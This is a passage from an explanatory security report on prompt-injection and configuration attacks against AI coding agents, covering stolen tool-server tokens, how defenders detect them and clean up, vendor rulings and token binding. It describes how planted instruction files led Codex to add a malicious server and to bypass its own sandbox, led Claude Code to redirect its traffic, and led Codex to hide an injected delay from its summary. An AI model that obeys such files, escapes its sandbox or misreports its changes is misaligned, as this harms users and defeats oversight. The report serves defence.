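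The user must also start an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever reports that about half of its customers do this, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that they had started Claude Code there more than 1,300 times. The figure doesn't mean that half of all developers work this way, because Forever's customers are companies and one employee may be enough to put a company in that half.

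Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` where there is no `CLAUDE.md`, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains. It looks for the file in the working folder and every folder above it. An `AGENTS.md` in Downloads therefore also affects sessions in subfolders of Downloads, and one in the home directory could affect most of a developer's projects.

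#### Codex added a tool server

Forever ran the attacker's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Given any task, Codex first added a tool server called `project-tools` to `~/.codex/config.toml`. The server's start command installed the malicious package. Because `config.toml` applies to the whole machine, every later Codex session, in any project, would run the command again.

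Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The file containing the instructions is 13 KB long and looks like a set of engineering guidelines. Its length and dull tone seem to matter, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

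Codex's sandbox, which restricts what its commands can do, blocked network access. Codex got around this by starting a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts turned off. David says the file contained an instruction to do this, while KIberblick quotes Forever as saying the model wrote the setting itself. Both may be true if the model turned a general instruction into a specific command.

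It is less clear what the package would have done to the customer. David notes that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows, but the file started the installation with a program that exists only on macOS. This uncertainty doesn't affect the finding that Codex edited its own settings.

#### Claude Code redirected its model traffic

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own `CLAUDE.md` because they found Claude much harder to fool. Their file led Claude Code to set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in the project's `.claude/settings.json` to a server they controlled. From then on, Claude Code sent its model requests to that server, along with the user's login token. The researchers used a captured token with Anthropic's real service, which treated their requests as the victim's.

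Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. It normally shows a prompt for a person to approve such an edit, and KIberblick credits this prompt with stopping the attack in the other half. Help Net Security reports that the model also often refuses changes that look wrong, so the prompt may be only part of the reason.

The next time Claude Code starts in the folder, the attacker's server can pose as the model and send commands for Claude Code to run. The file was also meant to make Claude Code start a helper agent, which would connect to the attacker's server immediately. In about a fifth of tests, this let the researchers run code in the same session.

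Neither Help Net Security nor KIberblick gives the versions of Codex and Claude Code or the number of attempts, so the percentages could be based on ten runs or several hundred. The two rates also can't be used to measure how much safer one agent is than the other, because the files were different and contained instructions to make different changes.

### Which results apply to tool servers?

| Finding | Connection affected | Evidence about a remote tool server's address |
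|---|---|---|
| Mitiga's repository hook | Tool server | Direct: the hook changed the address, and the proxy captured a token |
| Belt's study of approvals | Tool server | Strong: the code doesn't recheck the URL, but the test changed a command |
| Mindgard's and Breen's tests | Tool server | Good: agents load changed server entries, but the tests used commands |
| Forever's Codex test | Tool server | Partial: Codex edited the right file, but added a new server |
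| Forever's Claude Code test | Model | None directly |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Model | None directly |

Forever's Codex result comes closest to showing that a text file alone could redirect Maren's tracker. Codex already writes to the file that holds the tracker's address, and changing one URL is a smaller edit than adding a server. The edit also wouldn't require escaping the sandbox to install a package. But Forever didn't test this edit, and the 90% success rate may not carry over to a different instruction.

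The gap is wider for Claude Code because it stores user-level and local tool-server addresses in `~/.claude.json`, not in the project settings file that Forever's test changed. Claude Code might refuse to edit `~/.claude.json` more or less often than the project settings file.

An attacker who controls the model connection can still read data from tool servers whose addresses are correct. When Maren asks about open bugs, her agent gets them from the real tracker and sends them to the model as part of the conversation, where the attacker can read them. The attacker could also pose as the model and ask the agent to search the tracker for something else, subject to any approvals Maren's settings require. The agent would send her access token only to the real tracker, but the attacker would get the search results.

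## What can a stolen token do, and how is the theft noticed and ended?

An attacker with a stolen access token can do whatever its scopes and the user's permissions allow, until the token expires or the service revokes it. The theft is hard to spot in the service's logs because the requests appear under a real user's name, but a changed server address is visible on the user's machine. To end the theft, the user must remove the code that changes the address before logging in again, or the attacker will get the new token too.

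### What decides the damage?

Atlassian's tool server, the one Mitiga used, divides its tools into groups, each with its own scope. Atlassian's *Supported tools* lists them as of 2 November 2026. These are some of the most important:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `read:jira:agent-interface` | Read issues, comments, change histories and attachments |
| `search:jira:agent-interface` | Search issues |
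| `write:jira:agent-interface` | Create and edit issues, add comments and attach files |
| `write:confluence:agent-interface` | Edit, move and archive pages, change who can see them and create public links |
| `write:bitbucket:agent-interface` | Commit code, merge pull requests and run build pipelines |
| `delete:jira:agent-interface` | Permanently delete issues, comments and attachments (off by default) |
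| `manage:jira:agent-interface` | Create projects and change their settings (off by default) |

The write scopes allow more than editing. An attacker could use the Confluence write scope to create a public link to a confidential page, and the link would presumably keep working after the token expired. With the scope for Bitbucket, Atlassian's code-hosting service, an attacker could merge a change into the company's software. In June 2026, Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* still listed the Bitbucket tools as requiring an API token, so OAuth tokens have gained access to them since then.

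A stolen token has only the scopes the user approved, and an administrator can turn off whole groups of tools. The attacker can't exceed the user's permissions, so an administrator's token can give an attacker more access than a new employee's. According to Atlassian's *Configuring OAuth 2.1*, a token is typically valid for one Atlassian site, and the tool server checks this, so a token for an employer's site should not work on a client's.

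Mitiga points out that the user doesn't have to consent again before a sensitive operation. Atlassian's documentation is consistent with this, since it separates reading, writing and destructive operations for many tools but relies on the agent to ask for confirmation. An attacker who sends requests from their own program can skip the confirmation.

Atlassian doesn't publish the lifetime of its tool server's tokens. One of its support articles says only that these sessions end much sooner than the 30-day idle limit for ordinary logins. Atlassian's *OAuth 2.0 (3LO) apps* covers only programs that developers register in its developer console, so the tool server's rules may differ. For those programs, a refresh token expires after 90 days without use, and each use produces a new one with another 90 days.

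If the tool server has similar rules, an attacker who also has the refresh token could keep access for months. A single interception gives the lasting foothold Mitiga describes only if the attacker gets the refresh token or the address stays changed.

### Do the requests come from Anthropic's network?

Mitiga argues that the service's logs look normal because Claude Code's requests arrive from Anthropic's network. It shows a row from Atlassian's audit log with the address 160.79.106.11. That address is within 160.79.104.0/21 (160.79.104.0 to 160.79.111.255), which Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists as a range for outgoing requests, including calls to tool servers.

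However, Claude Code on a developer's own machine doesn't normally reach tool servers this way. It connects directly from the user's computer, according to Anthropic's guidance for tool-server developers. Anthropic warns that a server that accepts connections only from Anthropic's IP addresses won't work with Claude Code.

When a user adds a tool server as a connector, which is stored in their Claude account instead of a settings file, requests to that server come from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* explains that this applies on the web, in the desktop app and on phones. Claude Code can use these connectors too, and its requests to them also go through Anthropic's cloud.

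The row in Mitiga's post probably shows the attacker's use of the token rather than the victim's ordinary work. After capturing the token, Mitiga asked Claude to use it, and captioned the row as an example of Claude acting for the user. Mitiga says this Claude ran in a sandbox that sent its traffic through Anthropic's gateway, which sounds more like a session in Anthropic's cloud than a normal installation on a laptop.

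Whether the address looks normal therefore depends on how the company uses Claude. If its employees use Atlassian through connectors, requests from Anthropic's network are routine, and an attacker's requests through a Claude cloud session would look the same. The address doesn't identify the customer, because Anthropic uses the same range for all its customers. If the developers use only Claude Code with server entries in `~/.claude.json`, a request from Anthropic's network is unusual and worth investigating. Mitiga's attack targets this second group, so the claim is backwards for them. *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* (Underhill, 2026) repeats the claim without distinguishing between the two groups.

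For them, the logs can still look normal if the proxy runs on the developer's own machine, because Atlassian then sees the usual address.

An organisation can also restrict Atlassian tool calls to approved IP addresses. A stolen token then fails when the attacker uses it from elsewhere, although a local proxy would still work. Atlassian notes that some AI tools have their own outgoing addresses, which administrators may also need to approve. An organisation that approves Anthropic's whole range also lets in an attacker who uses a stolen token from a Claude cloud session.

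### What signs can a defender look for?

| Where | Sign | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A change to `~/.claude.json` | Claude Code updates the file itself |
| Machine | A server address on localhost | A local tool server or helper program |
| Machine | A server address on an unknown host | A company gateway or a newly added server |
| Machine | Trust in a folder the user never opened | A setup script that approved it in advance |
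| Machine | An unexpected program listening for connections | A development server, or an agent waiting for a login to finish |
| Network | Connections to an unfamiliar host | Ordinary development work |
| Network | Tool calls in the service's log without matching connections from the machine | A connector or a second computer |
| Audit log | Searches for passwords, or reading in unrelated projects | An agent searching widely for a legitimate task |
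| Audit log | Requests from an unfamiliar address | Travel, a home network or a connector |

#### On the machine

The most useful sign is the server address. Extracting the addresses from `~/.claude.json` and comparing them with an approved list works better than alerting on every change to the file. Claude Code writes to the file when a user trusts a folder or turns a server off, so those alerts would produce constant false alarms.

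Legitimate addresses can change. Atlassian stopped supporting its address ending in `/v1/sse` after 30 June 2026 and now gives `https://mcp.atlassian.com/v2/mcp`. A different path on `mcp.atlassian.com` may just be an old setting, but a different host needs an explanation.

Localhost addresses are harder to judge because legitimate tools also use them. Atlassian's *Troubleshoot and verify your setup* tells some users to allow `http://localhost:3334` and mentions `mcp-remote`, a helper that connects agents to remote tool servers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also opens a random local port to receive the result of a login. That port should close once the login ends. A program that listens on a local port for hours is more suspicious, especially if the configuration entry for a remote service such as Jira points to that port.

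If the agent unexpectedly asks for a login, the user should check the address before continuing.

#### In the network

When the proxy runs on the developer's machine, the agent's connection to it never crosses the network. A network monitor detects only the usual encrypted connection from that machine to Atlassian. But security software on the machine can detect that an unknown program made the connection instead of Claude Code.

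When the proxy is on the internet, the agent connects to an unfamiliar host. The machine also stops connecting directly to Atlassian's tool server, while the audit log still shows the developer's tool calls. A company that knows which of its developers use connectors could detect the redirection by comparing network records with the audit log.

Mitiga also recommends monitoring token refreshes. A refresh alone is weak evidence of theft because, according to Anthropic, Claude refreshes a token when a server rejects it and sometimes up to five minutes before it expires. Reuse of an old refresh token is stronger evidence because it suggests that two programs have copies. Atlassian's general OAuth rules include a check for this, but it ignores reuse within 10 minutes so that network errors don't trigger it.

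#### In the service's audit log

Atlassian logs the tool name, action and user for every call to its tool server, and offers this log on all its plans. Unusual calls are hard to identify, though. Mitiga gives the example of a search for tickets that mention credentials, which it says the user might run a dozen times a week. A defender would have to consider the time of day, the number of calls and the projects involved, and then ask the developer what she was doing.

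The log is less helpful for logins. With a paid security plan, it records the first user to authorise the tool server, but not later ones. *Enhance Audit Logs*, an Atlassian feature request, would add entries that let administrators track these connections. Until such entries exist, an administrator will usually miss the extra login that a changed address causes.

If an attacker only reads the data passing through the proxy, the log contains only requests that the developer's own agent made. A log with no suspicious entries therefore doesn't rule out theft.

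### How is revoking different from refreshing?

A grant is the permission a user gives a program to act for them at a service. When the program refreshes its tokens, it gets new ones under the same grant. Once the grant is revoked, the program needs the user's consent again before it can get another token.

Refreshing therefore does not remedy a theft, and it may not even disable the old tokens immediately. According to a reply in *The old access token will be revoked during the refresh token exchange*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, the old tokens remain valid for another 10 minutes.

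Deleting Claude Code's copies of the tokens, as `claude mcp remove` does, leaves the tokens valid at the service. Running `claude mcp logout` before removing the server also revokes them if the authorization server supports revocation. After an attack, however, Claude Code may have saved false login details, so it could send the revocation request to the wrong place. Revoking the grant on the service's own website is safer. The user should also look there for unfamiliar programs, because a proxy with its own login service would have a separate grant.

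Anthropic's advice on connectors is inconsistent. Its guide to custom connectors says a user can revoke permissions by disconnecting the connector in Claude. Its answers for developers say disconnecting removes the tokens from Anthropic's systems but leaves them valid at the service until they expire. After a suspected theft, it is safer to assume the tokens still work and revoke access at the service as well.

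Under Atlassian's general OAuth rules, a program stops working everywhere once the user revokes its grant. An administrator can't revoke an individual user's grant, only uninstall the program. If these rules also apply to the tool server, the affected developer has to take part in the clean-up.

Changing the Atlassian password makes the next token refresh fail, but it is not a substitute for revoking the grant. Atlassian says that changing the password back fixes the problem, so the grant evidently still exists.

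### Why does replacing the token first fail?

Suppose Maren's tracker entry points to a proxy, and a hook restores the proxy's address whenever she starts her agent. She sees strange searches under her name and replaces the token first:

| Time | What happens | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Maren revokes the grant | The old token, which no longer works |
| 10:05 | She logs in again, and her agent sends a request to the proxy | A new, working token |
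| 10:30 | She notices the wrong address and corrects it | The token from 10:05 |
| 10:45 | She restarts her agent, and the hook changes the address back | The token from 10:05, and any later token the agent sends |

She may not see another login page at 10:45, because Claude Code may still have the login she completed through the proxy at 10:05.

### What is the right order for the clean-up?

1. Isolate the machine from the network. A local proxy can then no longer send captured tokens out, and the agent can't send new ones to a proxy elsewhere. The attacker can still use tokens that have already left the machine.
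2. Remove the code that changes the address. This includes the malicious package, any hooks in the user's settings or in repositories, programs that start automatically, and the proxy itself. If it isn't clear what the malware did, reinstalling the system is safer.
3. Restore the server addresses and check every entry, including those for single projects. Remove trust flags for folders the user doesn't recognise. The command `claude mcp reset-project-choices` clears earlier approvals of project-level servers. Then start the agent without logging in to any tool server, close it and check the addresses again. If one has changed, some of the code is still there.
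4. Revoke the grant and its refresh tokens at the service, using a clean device. Do the same for every other service whose address had changed or whose tokens the malware could have read.
5. Log in again, after checking the address once more. The new token now goes only to the real tool server.
6. Review what the attacker could have read or changed.

With this order, a stolen token keeps working during the first three steps, so if the attacker is actively using it, the user should revoke the grant from another device as soon as the machine is isolated. This is safe as long as nobody logs in again on the affected machine before it is clean. The exception is malware like Miasma, which can delete the user's files when someone revokes a stolen token. Switching the machine off first prevents that but destroys any evidence held only in memory.

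The audit log for the time between revoking the grant and logging in again can help confirm that the revocation worked. If Maren uses no other agent or connector, it should show no tool calls under her name. Any such calls suggest that the attacker has another grant or that the service still accepts an old token.

The review should start from the time the address first changed, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. Claude Code's recent backups of `~/.claude.json` may help date the change. For Atlassian, the review should cover new public links, changed page permissions, merged code and edited issues, which could contain instructions meant for colleagues' agents. The company should also replace any passwords or keys in issues and pages the attacker could have read, because revoking the token does not disable them.

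## Is this a flaw in the agent or only a result of a compromised machine?

When a malicious program changes a server's address, the main failure is that the program could run under the user's account, and the agent's maker can reasonably argue that its product violated no security guarantee. This defence is weaker when the change originates in a repository or text file, because no malicious program is running until the agent acts.

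A vendor that accepts a report as a vulnerability normally fixes the problem and often publishes a CVE identifier, which companies use to find outdated software. If the vendor rules the report out of scope, users may not get a patch.

### What did Anthropic decide about Mitiga's report?

Mitiga discovered the problem on 23 March 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 10 April. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and ruled it out of scope on 12 April. According to Mitiga's paraphrase, Anthropic reasoned that the user has to give consent at the start and should know what that involves, and that the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, which makes many other things possible too. Mitiga calls the ruling "defensible" on the second ground.

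The argument from consent doesn't apply well to Mitiga's attack. The user agreed only to install a package. The install script then wrote the trust flag itself, so the user never agreed to trust the folder. The argument from code execution is much stronger because it doesn't depend on what the user agreed to.

### Why do vendors exclude compromised machines?

A threat model sets out which attackers a product should withstand. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes anyone who can run software under the user's account. Such an attacker can edit configuration files, replace programs and change PATH, the variable that determines which program starts when the user types a command. Chromium concludes that no application can seriously defend against such an attacker, and it applies the same reasoning to malware that a remote attacker controls. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* similarly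 begins with the principle that if a bad actor persuades you to run their program, your computer is "not solely your computer anymore".

Suppose Maren's agent kept a signed copy of the tracker's correct address and refused to use any other. A malicious program under her account could replace the agent with a modified version, or change PATH so that her usual command started that version. Either way, the check would never run. Island's *Chromium's security blind spot* adds that malware in a standard account can record keystrokes, take screenshots and read personal files, although some operating systems make this harder. An attacker with this access has other ways into Maren's tracker.

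Chromium applies the principle to an attack similar to Mitiga's. If someone installs a suitable certificate on a computer, a proxy can read the user's encrypted web traffic while Chrome still shows the connection as secure. Chromium accepts this because anyone who can install the certificate could also change Chrome itself. Mitiga's attack is easier because it only requires editing one line of a text file, but the same reasoning applies.

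OpenAI used this argument in 2025. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test with a malicious dependency, a library the project relies on. When the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment, it wrote an `AGENTS.md` file. Codex followed the file, added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and didn't mention it in its summary of the changes.

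NVIDIA reported the attack on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that it did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of an ordinary malicious dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that conclusion fair, because the dependency could already run code.

However, the attack did carry the delay out of the isolated environment where the library ran, because the agent included it in a pull request. If the developer merged the pull request and later removed the library, the delay would still be in the program. OpenAI had also asked whether a reviewer would see the change, and NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits.

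### Could ordinary malware do the same?

Mitiga accepts that the attacker must first run code, but argues that this attack goes further than a typical malicious package. The change outlasts the installation, remains after the token is replaced, reaches online services and is invisible to the user, although ordinary malware can do most of this too.

A malicious change to a tool-server configuration can outlast the package that made it, as Mini Shai-Hulud's hooks do. If the new address leads to a proxy on the internet, the change keeps working without malicious code on the machine. The same is true of the key that the malicious Claude Code extension added to the user's list of authorized SSH keys, and few people would call that list a flaw in SSH.

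Replacing a token also doesn't stop malware that stays on the machine. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how malware steals session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. The malware can copy existing cookies or wait for the user to log in to more accounts. If it waits, it gets the new credential the same way Mitiga's proxy does.

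It also isn't unusual for an attack on a laptop to reach online services. Criminals trade stolen cookies, which let attackers into accounts without a password. Mitiga's point still matters, because most of the harm is to the company's data at Atlassian, and Atlassian isn't compromised. An attacker who controls Maren's laptop can misuse her accounts from it, but that doesn't mean a token taken from the laptop has to work anywhere else.

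Mitiga's weakest argument is that the attack is invisible. Changing a server address usually triggers a new login and stays visible in the settings, whereas a program that copies a credentials file may give the user no sign.

By editing one line, an attacker can achieve what would otherwise require a program that hides, restarts and keeps stealing. That is a good reason to make the edit harder, even if Claude Code has no vulnerability in the strict sense. None of this shows that the agent failed to do something it could have guaranteed.

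### What have browser makers done about local malware?

Google has added protections to Chrome against attackers that Chromium's threat model excludes. The results suggest that these protections are worth having, but that attackers find ways around them.

#### Encryption tied to the application

Google (2024) introduced application-bound encryption in Chrome 127 for Windows in July 2024. Until then, Chrome had relied on a Windows feature that protects stored cookies from other users of the computer but not from other programs run by the same user. Now a service with system privileges checks which application is asking before decrypting the data. Malware therefore has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, and antivirus software is more likely to notice either. Google said at launch that malware with administrator rights could get around the protection.

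Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome's stored data protection* reports that bypasses appeared almost immediately and that someone published a bypass tool in October 2024. Google closed some of the gaps, and attackers found others. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Katz and Mouse Game*, the feature "raised the bar", but the makers of many infostealers (malware that collects credentials) wrote new code to get past it.

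In March 2026, reports described an infostealer called VoidStealer that took the key from Chrome's memory. VPN Central's *New VoidStealer variant bypasses Chrome ABE without injection or admin rights* cites the security company Gen Digital, which says VoidStealer was the first malware in real use to defeat the protection without raised privileges or injected code. If Gen Digital is right, malware had to use one of those two more noticeable methods for well over a year, which helped defenders. These reports don't measure whether fewer people had their cookies stolen.

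#### Sessions tied to the device

Device Bound Session Credentials are meant to make stolen cookies useless. Ackerman and colleagues write that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system. Chrome therefore creates a private key in the computer's security chip, and the key can't leave the machine. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if Chrome proves it has the key. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires.

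Google released Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) for Chrome on Windows in April 2026. In May, it announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that the feature was on by default for users of Workspace, its office software. Google reports a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but gives no figure.

The feature only works on websites that add support for it, and malware on the victim's machine can still act through the logged-in browser. Chrome creates the key at sign-in, which leaves the start of a session less well protected. Google is working on a way to use a key that the website already trusts.

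Like the macOS Keychain, encryption tied to the application would protect a saved token but not a new one that the agent sends to the wrong address after a tool server is redirected. Tying the token to a key held by the agent is more promising, because an attacker who captured the token would not have the key needed to use it.

Chromium still doesn't count attacks by local malware as browser vulnerabilities, but Google has made them harder to carry out. Anthropic's ruling on Mitiga's report may therefore be correct without being a good reason to leave the agent as it is.

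### Does trusting a folder settle the matter?

Vendors have rejected several other reports, arguing that the user trusted the folder or approved the action. These cases differ a good deal in what starts the attack, as the table shows.

| Reported by | What starts the attack | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, July 2025 | A malicious dependency | OpenAI planned no changes |
| Wiz, February to March 2026 | A disguised link in a repository | Anthropic rejected the report, while Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem |
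| Mindgard, February 2026 | A later change to a trusted repository | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closed the reports |
| Belt, 2026 | A changed server under an approved name | Anthropic closed the report |
| Mitiga, April 2026 | A malicious package | Anthropic ruled it out of scope |
| Forever Security, July 2026 | A file in a project | Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports |
| Immersive Labs, 2026 | Another branch of a trusted repository | Anthropic said the agent worked as designed |

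#### When the prompt names the wrong file

Wiz's *GhostApproval* tested six coding agents with a repository that contained a symbolic link, a file that points to another. The link looked like an ordinary settings file but led to a sensitive file outside the project. When Wiz asked Claude Code to edit the apparent settings file, the model's reasoning identified the real target, but the approval prompt named only the apparent one.

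Anthropic replied on 15 February 2026 that this was "outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the directory and then approved the edit. Wiz, which published the reply on 8 July, objects that approval means little if the prompt hides what the user is approving.

Wiz has the better argument. Chromium treats a misleading display as a security bug if it would lead a "reasonable and prudent" user into a wrong security decision, and a prompt that names the wrong file meets that standard. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic was the only one of the six vendors to say this wasn't a bug.

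Anthropic now warns users about such links. It told Wiz that the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz says it tested a later version, 2.1.42, so the warning may not have covered Wiz's case at first. Wiz confirms that versions 2.1.173 and later show the warning.

Anthropic also cited user approval when it responded to OX Security, which had found that MCP software would run any command in a local server's settings. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that this isn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. That reasoning doesn't apply to Mitiga's attack, in which a script changes the file without asking for approval.

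#### When the files change after approval

Anthropic gave its fullest defence of lasting folder trust to Kev Breen of Immersive Labs. The company places the security boundary at the moment the user trusts the folder, and says VS Code's folder trust works the same way. Breen accepts this description of the design but objects that trusting a repository isn't the same as trusting every branch a stranger proposes for it.

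The comparison is only partly right, because VS Code prompts the user again when a tool server's configuration changes. Claude Code has no such check for a changed server address, which is the case that matters to Maren.

OpenAI gave Mindgard a different reason for not asking again. Repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue, in which people accept requests without reading them, especially if several developer tools add their own. Mindgard answers that a project's tool-server settings rarely change, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. This is convincing for server addresses, though Breen concedes that some people would approve the new prompt without reading it too.

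#### When refusing makes the tool unusable

In the browsers built into Claude Desktop and VS Code, a local web page in a project could read files elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports of this because the user had trusted the project, according to Help Net Security. Forever's Gal Weizman responded that the trust prompt gives "zero protection" because people have to accept it to get any use out of the agent.

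Weizman is right that agreement to a single all-or-nothing question is weak evidence of what the user wanted to allow. Someone who accepts a project in order to fix a bug hasn't obviously agreed to a new address for her issue tracker. But "zero protection" is too strong. According to Mindgard, an agent typically falls back to a limited read-only mode if the user declines, and a cautious developer can open an unfamiliar project on an isolated machine. Forever gives no figures for how many people stop at the prompt.

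Anthropic may not apply its standard consistently either. It declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. If both reports described the same problem, trust in the folder can't have been the deciding factor.

### What changes when no malicious program is running?

A repository or text file can't log keystrokes or replace a program by itself, and opening it in a simple text viewer does nothing. If a developer opens it in an agent and the agent runs a command from it or rewrites the developer's settings, the agent has caused the compromise. Its maker can't then dismiss the attack as the result of a compromised machine, because that argument assumes the attacker's code was already running.

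Anthropic accepts that the agent is at fault where a repository acts before the user has agreed to anything. It fixed the flaws that Check Point reported in 2025, and *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* (Crosley, 2026) describes two more that Anthropic published on 18 March and 24 April 2026. Both let a malicious repository bypass Claude Code's trust dialog, and both had a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. In the March case, Claude Code read the repository's settings before checking whether the user trusted the folder, and one of those settings could satisfy the check.

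After the user accepts the dialog, the vendors rely on her consent, but Anthropic doesn't treat that consent as covering every setting. Adversa AI found that Claude Code blocks some dangerous settings when they come from a project, or shows a prominent warning first, but does neither for the settings that enable tool servers. Whether those settings should also be restricted is still disputed, but there is a strong case that they should, because a server entry can start a program or redirect a login.

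Attackers have already used this route. The Hacker News reports that the Miasma worm planted agent settings in a Microsoft Azure repository that ran its code when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response.

Plain text is harder to classify, because a coding agent is supposed to follow written instructions. In a test that The Hacker News (2026) describes, a README recommended running a security script. When the user asked for security testing, the agent ran the script, which started the attacker's program without an approval prompt. According to the article, Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, but none of them covers this route.

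TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever, which developed the Downloads attack, believes the agents work as designed, much like a browser that displays a phishing page, and that there is nothing to patch. The comparison understates what the agent does. A user still has to type a password into a phishing page, whereas Codex changed its own settings and installed the package. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program downloaded from the internet, as Help Net Security notes, but that protection doesn't apply to a text file.

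Chromium takes a stricter view of its own AI features. If hidden instructions in a web page make an AI feature take a harmful action or leak information, Chromium may treat that as a security issue and asks researchers to report it. It doesn't treat odd or misleading output as a vulnerability, and it expects web pages to influence what the model writes. By that standard, a vulnerability report would be warranted if a text file led Maren's agent to change her tracker's address, but not if a malicious package made the same edit.

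## What could agents and the protocol change so that an edited file is not enough?

The most effective change would be to tie each access token to a private key that only the agent has, so that a proxy could receive the token but not use it. MCP doesn't yet include this protection. Agents could also detect when a server's address changes, and a company's login system could refuse to approve tokens for unknown addresses. These changes would make editing one line of a configuration file much less useful to an attacker, but they wouldn't fully stop a malicious program that stays on the machine and acts as the user.

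| Change | What it prevents | What still works for the attacker | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tokens in the system's credential store | Copying saved tokens from a file | A new login through the proxy | Codex where a keyring exists, and probably Claude Code on macOS |
| Tie saved tokens to the server's address and issuer | Sending a saved token to the proxy | A new login through the proxy | Claude Code ties them to the address |
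| Ask again when a server entry changes | Silent use of a new address or command | Forging the approval, or a careless click | Cursor and VS Code |
| Protect the stored approvals | Forging trust flags | Replacing the agent itself | Administrator-controlled settings only |
| Stop the agent from editing its own settings | Changes caused by a text file | Install scripts and hooks | Partly, in Claude Code and Codex |
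| Tie tokens to a key (DPoP) | Use of a captured token | Malware that can use the key | Not yet part of MCP |
| Let the company's login system approve servers | Tokens for unapproved servers | A fallback to the ordinary login | Claude and VS Code, as an option |

### What could agents change without a new protocol?

#### Protecting saved tokens

A credential store makes saved tokens harder to copy, but it doesn't protect a new token that the agent sends to a changed address. The Model Context Protocol authorization page requires agents to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage but lets the agents choose how.

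Tying each saved token to the server's address has the same limit. Adding the issuer to the label also prevents the agent from using one login service's credentials at another. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that before the July 2026 revision, agents could present one login service's client ID to another, which sometimes accepted it.

#### Asking again after a change

Before logging in, an agent could warn Maren that the server's address has changed, with a message such as "tracker was at `mcp.tracker.example` and is now at `proxy.example`". SecretSpec found that Claude Code already saves each server's name and address with the token, so it would only have to look for a saved entry with the same name and a different address.

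For a local server, the agent should compare the whole command, including its arguments, because changing one argument can make a harmless program run something else. According to Auth0, MCP already requires agents to get the user's explicit consent before they install or run a local server. Maren's tracker is a remote server, so that rule doesn't cover it.

The new prompt would work best against a change in a repository. Someone who edits `.mcp.json` through a pull request normally can't edit the approvals in Maren's home directory, so her agent would detect the difference. But if the agent keeps its record of the approved address in an ordinary file, an install script can edit both that file and `.mcp.json`, and the agent will detect no change.

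Users may also approve the new address without thinking, though the prompts would be rare. An agent could skip the prompt when only the path changes, but it would then miss a switch to another customer's server on a shared host.

With a reliable public list of server addresses, the agent's prompt could also show whether the tracker's maker recognises the new host. The Model Context Protocol authorization group leaves server identity to separate projects on server descriptions and registries. A description from the server itself wouldn't help here, because a proxy could supply its own.

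#### Protecting the approvals

Agents could keep approvals where an ordinary program can't change them, such as in a file that only an administrator can write. This would protect the approvals from an install script, but a developer who often adds servers would have to enter an administrator password each time.

Another method is to leave the settings in a normal file and add a cryptographic code computed from the approved entries and a secret key:

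*code* = MAC(*key*, *server name* + *address* + *command*)

A program that changes the address can't compute the new message authentication code (MAC) without the key, so the agent would notice the change. The key would have to be in a credential store that other programs can't read. If any program running as Maren can get the key, as Netwrix found for VS Code's encrypted secrets, it can also compute a valid code.

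Malware could still replace the agent with a version that skips the check, but security software is more likely to detect that than a changed URL.

An install script can't change the address of a Claude connector, because connectors aren't stored in the local file. It could still add a local server that resembles the connector, and Maren might then log in to it.

#### Limiting what the agent can edit

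An agent doesn't normally need to change its own server list to fix a bug, so its maker could allow such changes only through a settings screen or a separate command that a person has to confirm. This would address attacks like Forever Security's, in which a text file led Codex to add a server.

The restriction has to cover every program the agent starts. In Forever's test, Codex escaped its sandbox by starting a second copy of itself without a sandbox. A rule that covers only the agent's file-editing tool would also miss a shell command that writes to the same file. The operating system can enforce a broader rule, but that rule still wouldn't cover an install script that Maren runs in her own terminal.

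### How does DPoP make a captured token useless?

A sender-constrained token works only with a private key held by the program it was issued to. The most suitable method for coding agents is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which became a standard, RFC 9449, in September 2023. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request and that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, accepts it.

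DPoP addresses the problem that a changed server address creates. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues note that a client has to show its access token to every server it uses, and one of those servers may be counterfeit. Restricting each token to one audience can prevent misuse, but they say this has proved too cumbersome for many deployments. They consider tying the token to its sender more robust.

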